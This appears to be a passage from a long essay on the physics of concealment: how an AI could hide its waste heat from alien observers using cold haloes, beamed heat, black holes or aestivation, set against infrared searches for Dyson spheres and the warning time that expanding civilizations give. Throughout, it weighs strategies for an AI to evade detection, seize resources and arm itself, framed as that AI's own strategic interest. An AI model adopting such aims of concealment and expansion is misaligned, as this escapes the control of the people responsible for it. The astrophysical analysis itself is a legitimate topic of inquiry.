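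The AI can't get the saving with a refrigerator. To remove heat Q from a chip at 10 K and release it at 300 K, even a perfect refrigerator needs 29Q of work, so the surroundings receive 30Q, which exactly cancels the gain. The computer has to be somewhere already cold, and a lone object around the Sun cools to 10 K only at about 775 AU, far beyond Pluto.

An AI that needs a fixed amount of computing can hide better by running colder. If it works at the Landauer minimum, cooling from 300 K to 10 K cuts both its power use and its waste heat by a factor of 30. But its radiators must be 27,000 times larger, because each square metre radiates 810,000 times less heat. An AI that wants as much computing as possible will use the saved power for more computing and give off as much heat as before.

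Reversible computing could reduce the heat further. Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. A computer can in principle keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the steps backwards to restore its memory without erasing anything. It would still have to erase bits to correct errors. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out a second cost, a kind of friction that grows when the computer runs faster. If each operation takes a time t, friction produces entropy a/t, and errors that occur at a steady rate add bt, where a and b depend on the hardware. The total,

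a/t + bt,

is smallest when t is √(a/b), and it is then 2√(ab). Running slower than that makes things worse, because errors pile up. Cutting the error rate to a quarter halves the minimum entropy but doubles the time per operation. So a patient AI can think with very little heat, but it can't think with none, and an AI under attack may not be able to afford the delay. Reversible computing is also no help with the heat from factories or launches.

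### Slysh haloes

The astronomer V. I. Slysh argued in 1985 that efficient builders would make their structures cold. Garrett (2026), in the preprint *Slysh haloes*, develops the idea for civilizations that use most of their energy for computing. They would scatter thin panels through the outer part of a star's planetary system, where the temperature is between about 28 and 5 K, instead of enclosing the star. Around the Sun this region runs from roughly 100 to 3,000 AU. Around a faint red dwarf, the most common kind of star, all of it can lie within 120 AU. The panels would intercept only a tiny share of the starlight, so the star would look normal in visible light.

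Garrett shows that the same panel can serve as collector and radiator at any distance from the Sun. It absorbs light on one face, radiates from both, and settles at the temperature where the two balance. The very weak sunlight that far out just makes the panel colder, which is what the builder wants. Garrett also estimates how much material a halo would need, assuming film at 12 K that weighs 5 grams per square metre.

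| Power used | Mass of film | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 watts (humanity today) | 4 × 10^13 kg | A fifth of Halley's comet |
| 7 × 10^19 watts | 1.5 × 10^20 kg | A fifth of Ceres, the largest asteroid |
| 3.8 × 10^22 watts (a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output) | 8 × 10^22 kg | 1.3 times the present Kuiper belt |
| 3.8 × 10^26 watts (all of the Sun's output) | 8 × 10^26 kg | Two fifths of Jupiter |

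Garrett and Wright agree about the physics but disagree about which resource is the main limit. Wright assumes that material is scarce, which favours small, hot structures. Garrett thinks that energy matters more to a civilization that plans to last, and that thin film is easy enough to make from comets and asteroids. An AI worried about aliens has another reason to save energy, since using less also makes it dimmer.

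Garrett doesn't think these haloes would be hard to see. Cold structures have to be large, and they give off their heat at far-infrared and submillimetre wavelengths (tenths of a millimetre to about one millimetre), where the star is faint. For the same total power, a halo at 10 K would be 14 times as bright at a wavelength of 0.87 millimetres as one at 30 K. The Herschel space telescope and the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope in Hawaii have already surveyed hundreds of nearby stars for cold dust. Observations as sensitive as the Hawaiian ones could detect a halo 33 light-years away that gave off about 7 × 10^19 watts, or one around the nearest star that gave off about 7 × 10^17 watts. Haloes around the closest Sun-like stars would look large on the sky, so the blurrier all-sky maps from the Planck satellite would suit them better. The ALMA array in Chile and the NOEMA array in France could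 pick out smaller or more distant ones.

Garrett calculates that Planck's catalogue should contain any complete 10 K shell around a Sun-like star within about 8,000 light-years, perhaps labelled as something else. Making a Dyson sphere this cold would therefore hide it from a mid-infrared survey, but not from Planck if it were within that distance.

Hiding looks easier for an AI that uses less power. The detection limit of 7 × 10^19 watts is 3.5 million times the power humanity uses. To detect a halo that used as much power as humanity does, these telescopes would need to be about 35,000 times more sensitive, even at the distance of the nearest star.

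Observers might also mistake a halo for dust. Garrett proposes a test based on how each radiates, since natural dust radiates less efficiently at longer wavelengths, while thick panels radiate about equally well at all of them. Garrett concedes that panels with a specially made surface could defeat this test, and relies on others, such as the halo's shape and whether it moves with its star. Moving with the star would rule out a distant background galaxy, but real dust discs do that too. An AI that could choose both the surface and the layout of its panels might therefore make its halo quite hard to tell from a ring of comet debris.

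### Putting the heat somewhere else

An AI that can't reduce its heat could try to keep it away from observers, for example by sending it out in a narrow beam. But only energy the AI hasn't used can leave as a laser or radio beam, which carries hardly any entropy. By Wright's formula, a sphere at 1 AU could beam away 97% of the Sun's output and would have to release the other 3% as heat at about 161 K. That 3% is still about 500 billion times as much power as humanity uses. The AI also couldn't use the beamed energy for thinking or building, so it would do better not to collect the starlight at all.

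The energy the AI uses ends up as heat, and it can aim that heat only by using bigger radiators, because a surface at a given temperature can send only so much radiation in any one direction. Squeezing the heat into 1% of the sky takes about 25 times the radiating area, and anyone inside the beam sees a source 100 times brighter than before. The AI could point the beam out of the galaxy's disc, where there are few stars, but it would be exposed if anyone lived in that direction or a probe ever crossed the beam. The lasers that Kipping and Teachey proposed for cloaking a planet have a similar weakness, since they work only if the AI knows where the observers are.

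A black hole would swallow the heat for good. Large ones are much colder than the background radiation, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), mention in a note. They are also very small targets. A black hole with ten times the Sun's mass captures light that comes within about 77 kilometres of its centre. Even if the AI surrounded it completely with radiators at 300 K, the most heat it could take in would be

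4π × (77,000 m)² × σ × (300 K)⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10^13 watts,

which is less than twice what humanity uses. Hotter radiators would push in more. At 3,000 K the AI could get rid of about 1,700 times humanity's use, although nine tenths of the energy going in would come from the pumps that raised the heat to that temperature. That is plenty for the archive AI and almost nothing compared with a star. The nearest known black hole is also about 1,600 light-years away, so an AI starting on Earth would have to make a long journey before it could hide there.

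The AI could instead heat something closer, such as the Moon. Warming the Moon's interior by ten degrees would absorb about as much heat as humanity now produces in a million years, and heat buried deep in rock takes longer than that to reach the surface. But an AI using the Sun's whole output would produce that much heat in about two seconds.

Storing energy before using it runs into a similar limit. Garrett gives the capacity of chemical storage as about one electronvolt per atom, the energy of a typical chemical bond. The Sun's output would fill an Earth's mass of batteries with that capacity in about 16 hours. Wright adds that a structure that kept absorbing energy at that rate would soon break apart. Antimatter would store far more, but making it from sunlight leaves the same 3% waste heat as beaming the energy away. The simplest store is unburned fuel, which gives off no waste heat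 until an AI uses it.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg and colleagues argued that advanced civilizations might have a good reason to save their fuel for a very long time. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and by Landauer's principle a joule can erase more bits at a lower temperature. They calculated that the temperature will stop falling in about 1.4 trillion years, at around 3 × 10^−30 K, because the accelerating expansion of space produces its own faint radiation. Energy saved until then could power about 10^30 times as much computing as it can now. By that estimate, the mass of Earth could eventually power more computing than the whole observable universe could if it were used today.

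Under the aestivation hypothesis, named after animals that sleep through hot summers, a civilization would expand early and briefly to secure its resources, then shut almost everything down. It would use so little energy that it would be "effectively stealthy", even though it wouldn't be trying to hide. It also wouldn't need to cover the stars to collect their light. A star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilization that could one day convert matter directly into energy would lose little by letting the stars shine.

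A sleeping civilization isn't entirely safe, because it still has to guard its fuel. Sandberg and colleagues expect automatic systems to stop younger civilizations from launching self-copying probes, much as Vinding's quiet rulers would. They also thought many civilizations might stay at home because a modest amount of computing would eventually satisfy them, as it would the archive AI. They called this strategy risky, because expanding civilizations may be around.

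The hypothesis predicts something astronomers can check, because some sleepers would want to stop their resources from drifting away or being lost when galaxies collide. Steering a galaxy away from a collision over a billion years would release about 500 trillion times the Sun's output, and nobody has seen anything like it. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that any sleepers near us must either care only about the resources in their own neighbourhood or not mind losing contact with the rest.

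Bennett and colleagues rejected the argument for waiting until the universe cools. That argument assumes that a computer has to dump its entropy into the background radiation, but today's universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, which can take in entropy too. Suppose an AI has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the entropy into the cold rock until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits this can erase depends on how far the rocks started from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky. Waiting can help only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to equilibrium.

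The reply also reverses the advice. Uncontrolled matter steadily loses its potential to do useful work, as stars do when they shine into empty space, so a civilization that wants to compute has a reason to take over as much of it as it can, soon. Bennett and colleagues also found a use for matter that has already reached equilibrium. An AI could trap some of the background radiation in an insulated box and run an engine between the warmer matter and the colder radiation. The AI would lose nothing by doing this early, because the entropy would end up in a box it controls rather than in the open sky.

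This undercuts the idea that efficiency will keep advanced civilizations quiet, but not the case for shutting down for safety. An AI that shuts down because it fears a hunter gains no extra computation, but it still gives off less heat. It might not even have to shut down completely. If the entropy can go into rock, a small AI could compute now and warm the inside of a moon, as in the example above, instead of radiating the heat into space.

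### "There is no stealth in space"

In online debates about whether aliens might be hiding, people often object that "there is no stealth in space", a slogan usually applied to starships. A ship as cold as the background radiation would be hard to find, but it couldn't carry a crew or go anywhere. One forum commenter extended the slogan to whole civilizations. Another replied with a list of hiding places, including a city 50 kilometres underground, low-energy computers in the cloud of comets around a star, and the empty space between galaxies. The first answered that the more mass and energy a civilization uses, the more detectable it becomes, so one that wants to hide has to stop growing almost as soon as it starts.

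The slogan is right about an agent that uses a star's output. None of the methods in this section could hide anywhere near the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and radiating the heat at a lower temperature only changes which telescopes can detect it. An AI whose goals require that much energy can hide only by delaying its use, as Armstrong suggested, and it will become visible when it starts using the energy.

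The less power an AI uses, the harder its waste heat is to detect. Earth absorbs and re-emits about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, some 6,000 times the power humanity uses. An AI on Earth could use 60 times as much power as humanity does now and add only about 1% to the planet's infrared glow. If it took that power from sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, it would add nothing. An observer light-years away would then have to look for signs other than total heat, such as hot spots or odd patterns in when the planet brightens.

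Distance also matters. By Garrett's figures, our telescopes could detect a cold halo that uses as much power as humanity from about 1,100 AU, well inside the Sun's cloud of comets. The range grows only with the square root of sensitivity, so an instrument a million times more sensitive would reach about 17 light-years. Older civilizations may well have such instruments, and a probe already in the Solar System wouldn't need them. The commenter who thought hiding was impossible pointed out that an underground city would cause strange seismic activity. That could reveal the city to someone who had landed a seismometer on the planet, but not to an observer 1,000 light-years away.

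## What infrared searches have found and missed

How much waste heat an AI could emit without being noticed depends on who is looking. Nobody can test an alien telescope, but astronomers have spent decades using human ones to look for the waste heat of other civilizations. Although they haven't confirmed any, their searches show how bright an AI would have to be for people to notice it, and how easily people could mistake it for something natural.

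### Stars with too much infrared

A star's temperature and size largely determine how much infrared light it should give off. Astronomers call any infrared light above that amount an infrared excess. Dust around a star produces an excess, and energy collectors would too.

The satellite IRAS mapped nearly the whole sky in the infrared in 1983. In 2009 the physicist Richard Carrigan searched its spectra for objects that glowed like a body at 100 to 600 K. IRAS could have detected a complete Dyson sphere with the Sun's output from about 1,000 light-years away, a region that contains roughly a million Sun-like stars. He found only a handful of candidates, all ambiguous.

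Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, has since looked for partial spheres. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) combined data from the European satellite Gaia, which measures the distances and visible brightness of stars, and WISE, a NASA telescope that surveyed the sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. In a sample of about 270,000 stars within some 330 light-years, at most about 1 in 50,000 could have a sphere at 300 K that captures 90% of the star's light. The limits are weaker for spheres that capture less light, because young stars are often still wrapped in dust that produces a similar infrared excess.

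Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars for possible Dyson spheres. They compared each star with models of a star partly enclosed by a sphere and excluded those that showed signs of youth. Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs, with an infrared excess that made up 7% to 17% of their total light.

Dust didn't explain the seven candidates well. According to *Project Hephaistos -- III* (2026), an infrared excess usually comes from a disc of dust, either around a star that is still forming planets or left over after they have formed. Violent collisions between planets can produce an "extreme debris disc" that gives off more than 1% of the system's light. But the only such discs known around red dwarfs belong to stars that also glow strongly in one colour of hydrogen light, a sign that gas is still falling onto them. The candidates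 lacked other signs of youth, and those whose spectra astronomers have studied looked like ordinary adult red dwarfs.

### Galaxies behind the stars

Other astronomers suspected that the heat came from galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, and within about 12 at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy directly behind a star would merge with it. Tongtian Ren and colleagues found radio sources close to several of the seven candidates. Only about 0.5% of red dwarfs give off steady radio waves strong enough to detect, so the radio waves probably came from distant galaxies with active black holes. Ren's group and Andrew Blain proposed that these were hot dust-obscured galaxies, a rare type in which a feeding black hole heats the thick dust around it.

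Astronomers used the James Webb telescope to test this on two candidates, D and E, that had no radio source. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) reports a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The galaxy near candidate D looks like a point of light and resembles the type that Ren and Blain had suggested. The one near candidate E is clumpy and is probably forming stars rapidly behind a lot of dust. Candidate D's star supplies about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 micrometres, 10% at 10 and 2% at 15, so the galaxy accounts for nearly all the supposed excess.

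A swarm or a debris disc couldn't have produced these images. At the temperature Suazo and colleagues inferred, about 180 K, it would have to orbit within roughly the Earth-Sun distance of its star. From more than 650 light-years away, it would look less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small for Webb to separate from the star.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitably bright galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths, which gives two or three false candidates. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applied to all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60 false candidates, though this is too high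 because other checks would have rejected many of them.

Galaxies may not explain all seven candidates. If hot dust-obscured galaxies are the whole explanation, there must be at least one for every two square degrees of sky, and about twelve times as many if each has to lie within one arcsecond of its star. Earlier surveys found about one per 30 square degrees. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that those surveys counted brighter galaxies, and fainter ones are probably much more common. For most of the seven, the position of the light also shifts between visible and infrared wavelengths, as it would if two objects were producing it, which supports the galaxy explanation.

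New candidates keep appearing. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (September 2026) describes one that shows up in every usable WISE exposure and that a known neighbour 6.1 arcseconds away can't explain. Dust remains a plausible explanation, and the WISE data can't rule out another source almost directly in line with the star.

The Hephaistos episode is mildly encouraging for an AI that wants to hide. A swarm that captured a tenth of a star's light might at first appear as one more unexplained infrared source among several that turned out to be galaxies. But explaining candidates D and E took only about two years and about two hours of Webb exposure per star. A real swarm would have looked different, with all the heat coming from the star's exact position and no galaxy nearby.

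### Whole galaxies

A civilization that covered many of a galaxy's stars would change the light of the whole galaxy. In 1999 James Annis looked for galaxies that were too dim for their size and motion, since galaxies that spin faster usually contain more stars and shine more brightly. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues looked instead for excess heat among about 100,000 objects that WISE had seen as extended patches. They found unusual galaxies, including red spirals that are forming few stars, but no convincing civilization. *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that both searches could set limits only on civilizations that used at least 50–80% of their galaxy's starlight.

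The limits were that weak because galaxies naturally produce a lot of infrared light. Young, massive stars form in dusty clouds that absorb their light and re-emit it as heat. A large black hole at the centre can warm the dust around it to hundreds of kelvins, about the temperature of a Dyson sphere. Griffith's group mainly compared a galaxy's brightness at a few infrared wavelengths. By that measure, a galaxy with a swarm absorbing half its starlight would look much like an ordinary galaxy with a dusty centre or a burst of star formation.

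In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) calculated an upper limit on the waste heat from each of 19,617 galaxies. They took the infrared light that WISE received from each galaxy, added three times the measurement error, and calculated how much waste heat there would be if all of this light were artificial, so they didn't have to separate waste heat from dust emission. For waste heat at 300 K, the typical upper limit was about 540 million times the Sun's output, or 1.8% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. For temperatures between 150 and 600 K, it ranged from 1.7% to 2.9%.

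They turned these maximums into a limit on how common such civilizations are. If a fraction f of galaxies contained a detectable one, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN).

If a fraction f of galaxies gave off very bright waste heat, the chance of finding none in a search of N galaxies would fall to 5% when fN is about 3. The search found none among 19,617 galaxies, so f is probably below 3/19,617, or about 1 in 6,500. That figure applies only to very bright waste heat, because the search could have detected fainter heat in fewer of the galaxies.

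The method has a serious gap because Huang and colleagues removed galaxies whose infrared colours suggested an active black hole or intense star formation, and a galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have the same colours. They argue that this hardly matters, because their limits barely change when they put these galaxies back. But that calculation assumes that none of the restored galaxies contains a civilization, which is what is in doubt. The limit of 1 in 6,500 therefore applies only to galaxies that look ordinary.

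### Telling heat from dust

Curtis and colleagues kept the galaxies that are hard to interpret and tried to model them. They fitted the light of 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to infrared, with a model that included stars, gas, dust and a central black hole. They then fitted each galaxy again with Dyson spheres added. The spheres would dim the starlight and add infrared, so they are easier to detect with a model that balances the energy absorbed and emitted than with infrared colours alone.

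To test what they could detect, Curtis and colleagues added simulated 300 K waste heat to the data in 1,419 test cases, with swarms covering from zero to 50% of the starlight. In old galaxies that form few stars, the method found about half of the simulated swarms once they covered 4–5% of the starlight. In spirals that are still forming stars, like the Milky Way, the swarms had to cover about 20%.

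Adding Dyson spheres to the model did not improve the fit for any of the 129 real galaxies. For the 29 old galaxies without a dominant black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight covered was 0.3%. For galaxies with very dusty active centres, the limit was much weaker, at 50–70%. The small sample also sets only a weak limit on how common such civilizations are. Up to 14.6% of similar galaxies could contain swarms that cover 5% of the starlight, and up to 2.6% could contain swarms that cover 25%.

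The galaxy M77, about 46 million light-years away, has a well-known active black hole, but in the model, Dyson spheres covering 18% of its starlight could explain its infrared light equally well. When Curtis and colleagues excluded the centre, the estimate for the rest fell to 10%, with enough uncertainty that it could be zero. Settlers would presumably spread across the whole disc, whereas dust heated by a black hole is concentrated near the centre.

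The opposite mistake, attributing artificial heat to natural sources, is more useful to an AI that wants to hide. When the group fitted galaxies containing artificial waste heat with a model that had no Dyson spheres, the fits wrongly included a bright black hole in quiet galaxies or overestimated their recent star formation rate by up to 40 times. An astronomer with no reason to suspect aliens could therefore record a settled galaxy as a natural one.

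A test with visible light could catch this error. Hot hydrogen gas gives off red and blue light in a nearly fixed ratio, about 2.86 to 1. Dust blocks more blue than red, which raises the ratio. A Dyson sphere captures starlight before it reaches the gas, so both colours dim together and the ratio stays the same. A galaxy with a lot of infrared light but little reddening would therefore be suspicious. The necessary spectra already exist for millions of galaxies, and Curtis and colleagues hope to extend their search to about ten million.

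An AI could also make itself harder to detect by enclosing only a galaxy's faint stars. The astronomer Brian Lacki pointed out in 2019 that these are far more numerous than the bright stars and last much longer, but that the brightest stars produce most of the light. The AI would therefore hold most of the stars for a very long time while capturing only a small share of the light. Lacki showed that this would still change the galaxy's colours, but less visibly than enclosing every star would.

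Infrared searches could also miss very cold swarms. Curtis and colleagues' limits apply only above about 100 K, because colder swarms glow at wavelengths that their data didn't cover. In 2016, Lacki searched about three million galaxies for the most extreme case, a whole galaxy enclosed by a screen barely warmer than the cosmic background, and found none. But that search doesn't rule out galaxies that are only partly covered, or the cold haloes that Garrett describes around single stars.

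### How much power could go unnoticed

A billion times humanity's present power use is only 0.005% of the Sun's output, or roughly one thousandth of the 7% covering fraction of the weakest Hephaistos candidate. The table compares this amount with other amounts of power.

| Power in watts | Compared with humanity's use | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | 1 | Humanity today |
| 1.2 × 10^17 | 6,000 times | Earth's own infrared glow |
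| 7 × 10^19 | 3.5 million times | A cold halo 33 light-years away that telescopes could detect, by Garrett's figures |
| 2 × 10^22 | 1 billion times | 0.005% of the Sun's output |
| 8 × 10^23 | 40 billion times | 7% of the output of a red dwarf that is 3% as bright as the Sun |
| 3.8 × 10^26 | 20 trillion times | A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun |
| 2 × 10^35 | 10^22 times | The typical maximum for a galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample, at 300 K |

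Hiding is harder than the 0.005% figure suggests, because the swarm's glow has to be compared with the Sun's light at the same wavelengths. The Sun gives off most of its energy as visible and near-infrared light and is much fainter at 22 micrometres. If an AI's machines gave off 2 × 10^22 watts at 300 K, they would add about 3% to the Sun's light at 12 micrometres and about 11% at 22 micrometres. WISE would have missed an excess of this size around candidates D and E, because its measurement errors for them were about 10% at 12 micrometres and 23–30% at 22 micrometres. WISE measured closer, brighter stars more accurately, so an 11% excess might show up around one of them, though astronomers would probably attribute it to dust.

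Around a red dwarf with 3% of the Sun's output, the same 2 × 10^22 watts would add about 25% to the star's brightness at 12 micrometres and 85% at 22. An AI that wants a fixed amount of power can therefore hide it better beside a bright star, but Lacki prefers faint stars because they last longer.

An AI could avoid using starlight altogether. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) considers a civilization that draws energy from a star's rotation. Taking half of it over a billion years would provide about 10^18 watts, or 50,000 times humanity's use. At about 3,300 light-years, the distance of a typical star that the Kepler telescope observed, the waste heat would be several orders of magnitude too faint for WISE to detect. However, the star's altered rotation would still be evidence of the civilization.

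Waste heat of 2 × 10^22 watts, about 170,000 times what Earth gives off, would be conspicuous to a telescope that could block a star's light and photograph its planets. The AI's machines couldn't all be on Earth, because its surface would have to be at about 5,100 K to radiate that much, nearly as hot as the Sun's. At 300 K, the machines would need a radiating area about 85,000 times Earth's surface area, spread through space. If brightness were the only limit, a telescope that could just detect Earth's heat could detect these machines from about 400 times as far away, but it would also need sharper images to separate them from the star at that distance.

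Curtis and colleagues calculated how humanity would look to an astronomer using their method in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 160,000 light-years away. The astronomer's telescope would blur the Sun together with about a thousand neighbouring stars. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would have about a tenth of the brightness required for detection with this method. Humanity would become clearly detectable only after enclosing the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years.

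### What an empty sky rules out

The null results count most against a universe where loud expansion is common. If many civilizations had filled their galaxies with warm Dyson spheres, some of the 19,617 galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample should have looked different, unless the search removed them. The lack of detections is mildly reassuring for an AI that wants to expand, since it suggests few powerful rivals are nearby. But it also means loud expansion has rarely succeeded, at least in this region, which is consistent with the grabby aliens model.

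Some of these galaxies could also have been empty when their light left them and have filled with settlers since. The typical galaxy in the sample is about 280 million light-years away, so astronomers see it as it was 280 million years ago. Curtis and colleagues estimate that settlers could spread across a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, even at 0.1 to 1 percent of the speed of light.

These searches could easily miss quiet expansion. If settlers lived around every one of the 100 billion or so stars in a galaxy like ours, and each system used 100 billion times as much power as humanity does, their combined waste heat would only just reach the typical maximum of 2 × 10^35 watts. A galaxy full of the small outposts that Ivliev imagined would emit many orders of magnitude less. Vinding's quiet rulers therefore remain possible, but the searches support neither their existence nor the case for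 concealment, because an uninhabited galaxy would look the same.

An AI shouldn't assume it can safely use any amount of power that human searches would miss. Humans have surveyed the whole sky in the mid-infrared only with small, blurry telescopes, and they use their sharper ones on only a few targets. Webb's total exposure time was less than two hours for each of candidates D and E. At that rate, one such telescope could examine all five million stars in Suazo and colleagues' sample in about 1,100 years, not counting the time it takes to turn between stars. That is too long for a human research project, but a civilization that has existed for a million years would have had time to do it.

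An older civilization could also build much sharper instruments. To see a ring of machines in Earth's orbit as separate from the Sun, at a distance of 1,000 light-years and a wavelength of 10 micrometres, it would need a telescope about 800 metres across, or several smaller ones linked across that distance. Humans already link telescopes on the ground more than 100 metres apart. With images that sharp, background galaxies would no longer cause much confusion, so an AI could not rely on observers mistaking its waste heat for a galaxy.

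Long records would make hiding harder. Human infrared surveys go back about forty years, so astronomers mostly have to judge each star by comparing it with similar ones. A civilization that had measured the Sun for a million years could compare the Sun with its own past. It would notice if the light at 22 micrometres rose by 11% within a few centuries, even if the final brightness were normal for a dusty star. A collision between planets can also brighten a star quickly in the infrared, but the dust would show the spectral features of rock. Its glow would also fade as the dust dispersed, while an AI's machines would give off heat for as long as they ran.

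## How much warning an expanding civilization gives

How much an observer can do after noticing an expanding civilization depends on how far its ships lag behind their light. That gap is the warning a hiding AI would get of someone else's expansion, or the warning others would get if the AI itself expanded.

### The gap between the light and the ships

With c for the speed of light, a civilization at distance D that expands at speed v and is visible from the first day gives a warning of

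D/v − D/c.

| Speed of the ships | Warning at 1,000 light-years | Warning at 1 million light-years | Share of the lit region not yet reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 9,000 years | 9 million years | 99.9% |
| 0.5c | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 87.5% |
| 0.9c | 111 years | 111,000 years | 27.1% |
| 0.99c | 10 years | 10,100 years | 3.0% |

The warning times do not include the effect of the universe's expansion. Over billions of light-years, cosmic expansion lengthens the warning because it delays ships more than light. Beyond some distance, the ships never arrive.

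The last column compares two spheres. After a time t, the light has filled a sphere of radius ct and the ships one of radius vt. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the ships have reached a share (v/c)³ of the lit region. The share they haven't reached is

1 − (v/c)³.

A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* left the "1 −" out of this formula, but the commenter's figures of 27.5% at 0.9c and 2.97% at 0.99c follow the correct form, apart from a small error in the first. The commenter concluded that sending messages to aliens is "a small net negative", because a message matters only if a hostile expander is near but hasn't arrived, and that expander could use the message to take humanity by surprise.

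Fast ships also look closer to their starting point than they are. At 0.9c, ships from a million light-years away travel for 1.11 million years, but an observer at their destination sees the whole journey in the last 111,000 years. When the ships appear to be halfway, they have already covered 95% of the distance.

Whether the warning is long enough depends on what the observer needs to build. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that automated factories could take Mercury apart and turn half of it into a Dyson swarm in about 31 years. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each new batch of collectors would power the removal of more rock. An AI would get 31 years of warning of an expansion that began 31 light-years away and spread at 0.5c, about 280 light-years away at 0.9c, or about 3,100 light-years away at 0.99c. A hidden AI that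 kept a good watch could therefore arm itself against most expanders in the galaxy. By Olson's calculation of the boundary, it would still end up with the smaller share of the space between it and the expander.

These distances assume that the observer notices the first light from the expansion. Each year the expander stays too dim to notice shortens the warning by a year, so an expander that delayed its construction as Armstrong proposed might give no warning.

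### How fast the ships could go

Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could travel at 0.5c, 0.8c or 0.99c, depending on how they brake. Launching is the easier part, because a coilgun (a line of magnetic coils) or a laser can stay at home and push the probe. At the other end the probe has to slow itself down with fuel it has carried all the way. If m₀ is its mass before braking, m₁ its mass afterwards and u the effective speed of its exhaust, the speed it can lose is

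c × tanh((u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)).

The exhaust speed is about 0.04c for nuclear fission, 0.08c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter. Because of the logarithm, the starting mass grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. The table gives the mass needed to deliver a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a tree.

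| Speed to lose | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 31 tonnes | 20 kg | 79 g |
| 0.8c | 32 million tonnes | 14 tonnes | 208 g |
| 0.99c | More than the mass of Jupiter | 1.3 billion tonnes | 3.2 kg |

They admit that the fission figures depend on a reactor with 90% of the theoretical efficiency, and that a small shortfall would raise the mass enormously. Dust is the other weak point, because at 0.99c a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. They would therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy and expect one to survive. Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, and they suggest that the fastest probes might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way. If so, an expander inside our own galaxy would probably travel more slowly and give more warning than one from another galaxy.

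In the discussion of *Hidden universal expansion*, one participant gave a 30% chance that a civilization can't expand faster than about 0.5c to 0.7c, because of dust, braking, the time probes spend copying themselves, and the steep rise in the energy needed near the speed of light. Armstrong replied that his paper was conservative, since a probe might brake by scooping up interstellar gas instead of carrying fuel.

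Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, argued that most ambitious civilizations would expand at about the same speed. Engineers on Earth are working on probes that would travel at 0.2c, and the energy needed to accelerate a probe becomes infinite at c. Any civilization with mature technology should therefore reach the same practical limit somewhere between the two.

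### How many expanders people should see

If slow expanders were common, people would probably have seen one by now. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, calculated how many should be visible. He couldn't know how often such civilizations arise, so he estimated the rate from when humanity appeared. Expanders use up the empty galaxies in which species like ours could appear, so if they were very common, humanity would have appeared improbably late. He set the rate by assuming that humanity appeared at the average date for species like ours, or one or two standard deviations later.

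He then ran 81 scenarios, combining these three dates with nine speeds and three models of how often cosmic disasters set life back. The table gives the average number of visible expanders in the model where disasters follow the observed rate of gamma-ray bursts, assuming no limit on the telescopes.

| Speed | Humanity arrived at the average date | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
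|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 0.3c | 2.1 | 19 | 67 |
| 0.5c | 0.40 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 0.7c | 0.11 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9c | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

At 0.9c the average was below one in all nine scenarios. Fast expanders must be rare, or humanity would have appeared too late, and any that started long enough ago would already have reached us. Olson thought earlier searches had probably ruled out slow expansion combined with a very late humanity.

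In 2018 Olson found a way to leave out the unknown birth rate. The rate affects both the number of visible expanders and the share of the universe they have taken, so one can be written in terms of the other. If h is the share already taken and v is the speed as a fraction of c, the chance of seeing at least one expander is

1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

Suppose expanders hold half the universe, close to the estimate by Hanson and colleagues. The chance of seeing one is 99% if they expand at 0.5c, 23% at 0.9c and 2% at 0.99c. An AI that sees an empty sky can therefore be fairly sure that slow expanders are not common, but it learns almost nothing about very fast ones. If it plans to hide until it sees a rival, the rivals it is most likely to see are slow ones, which would have given it plenty of time anyway.

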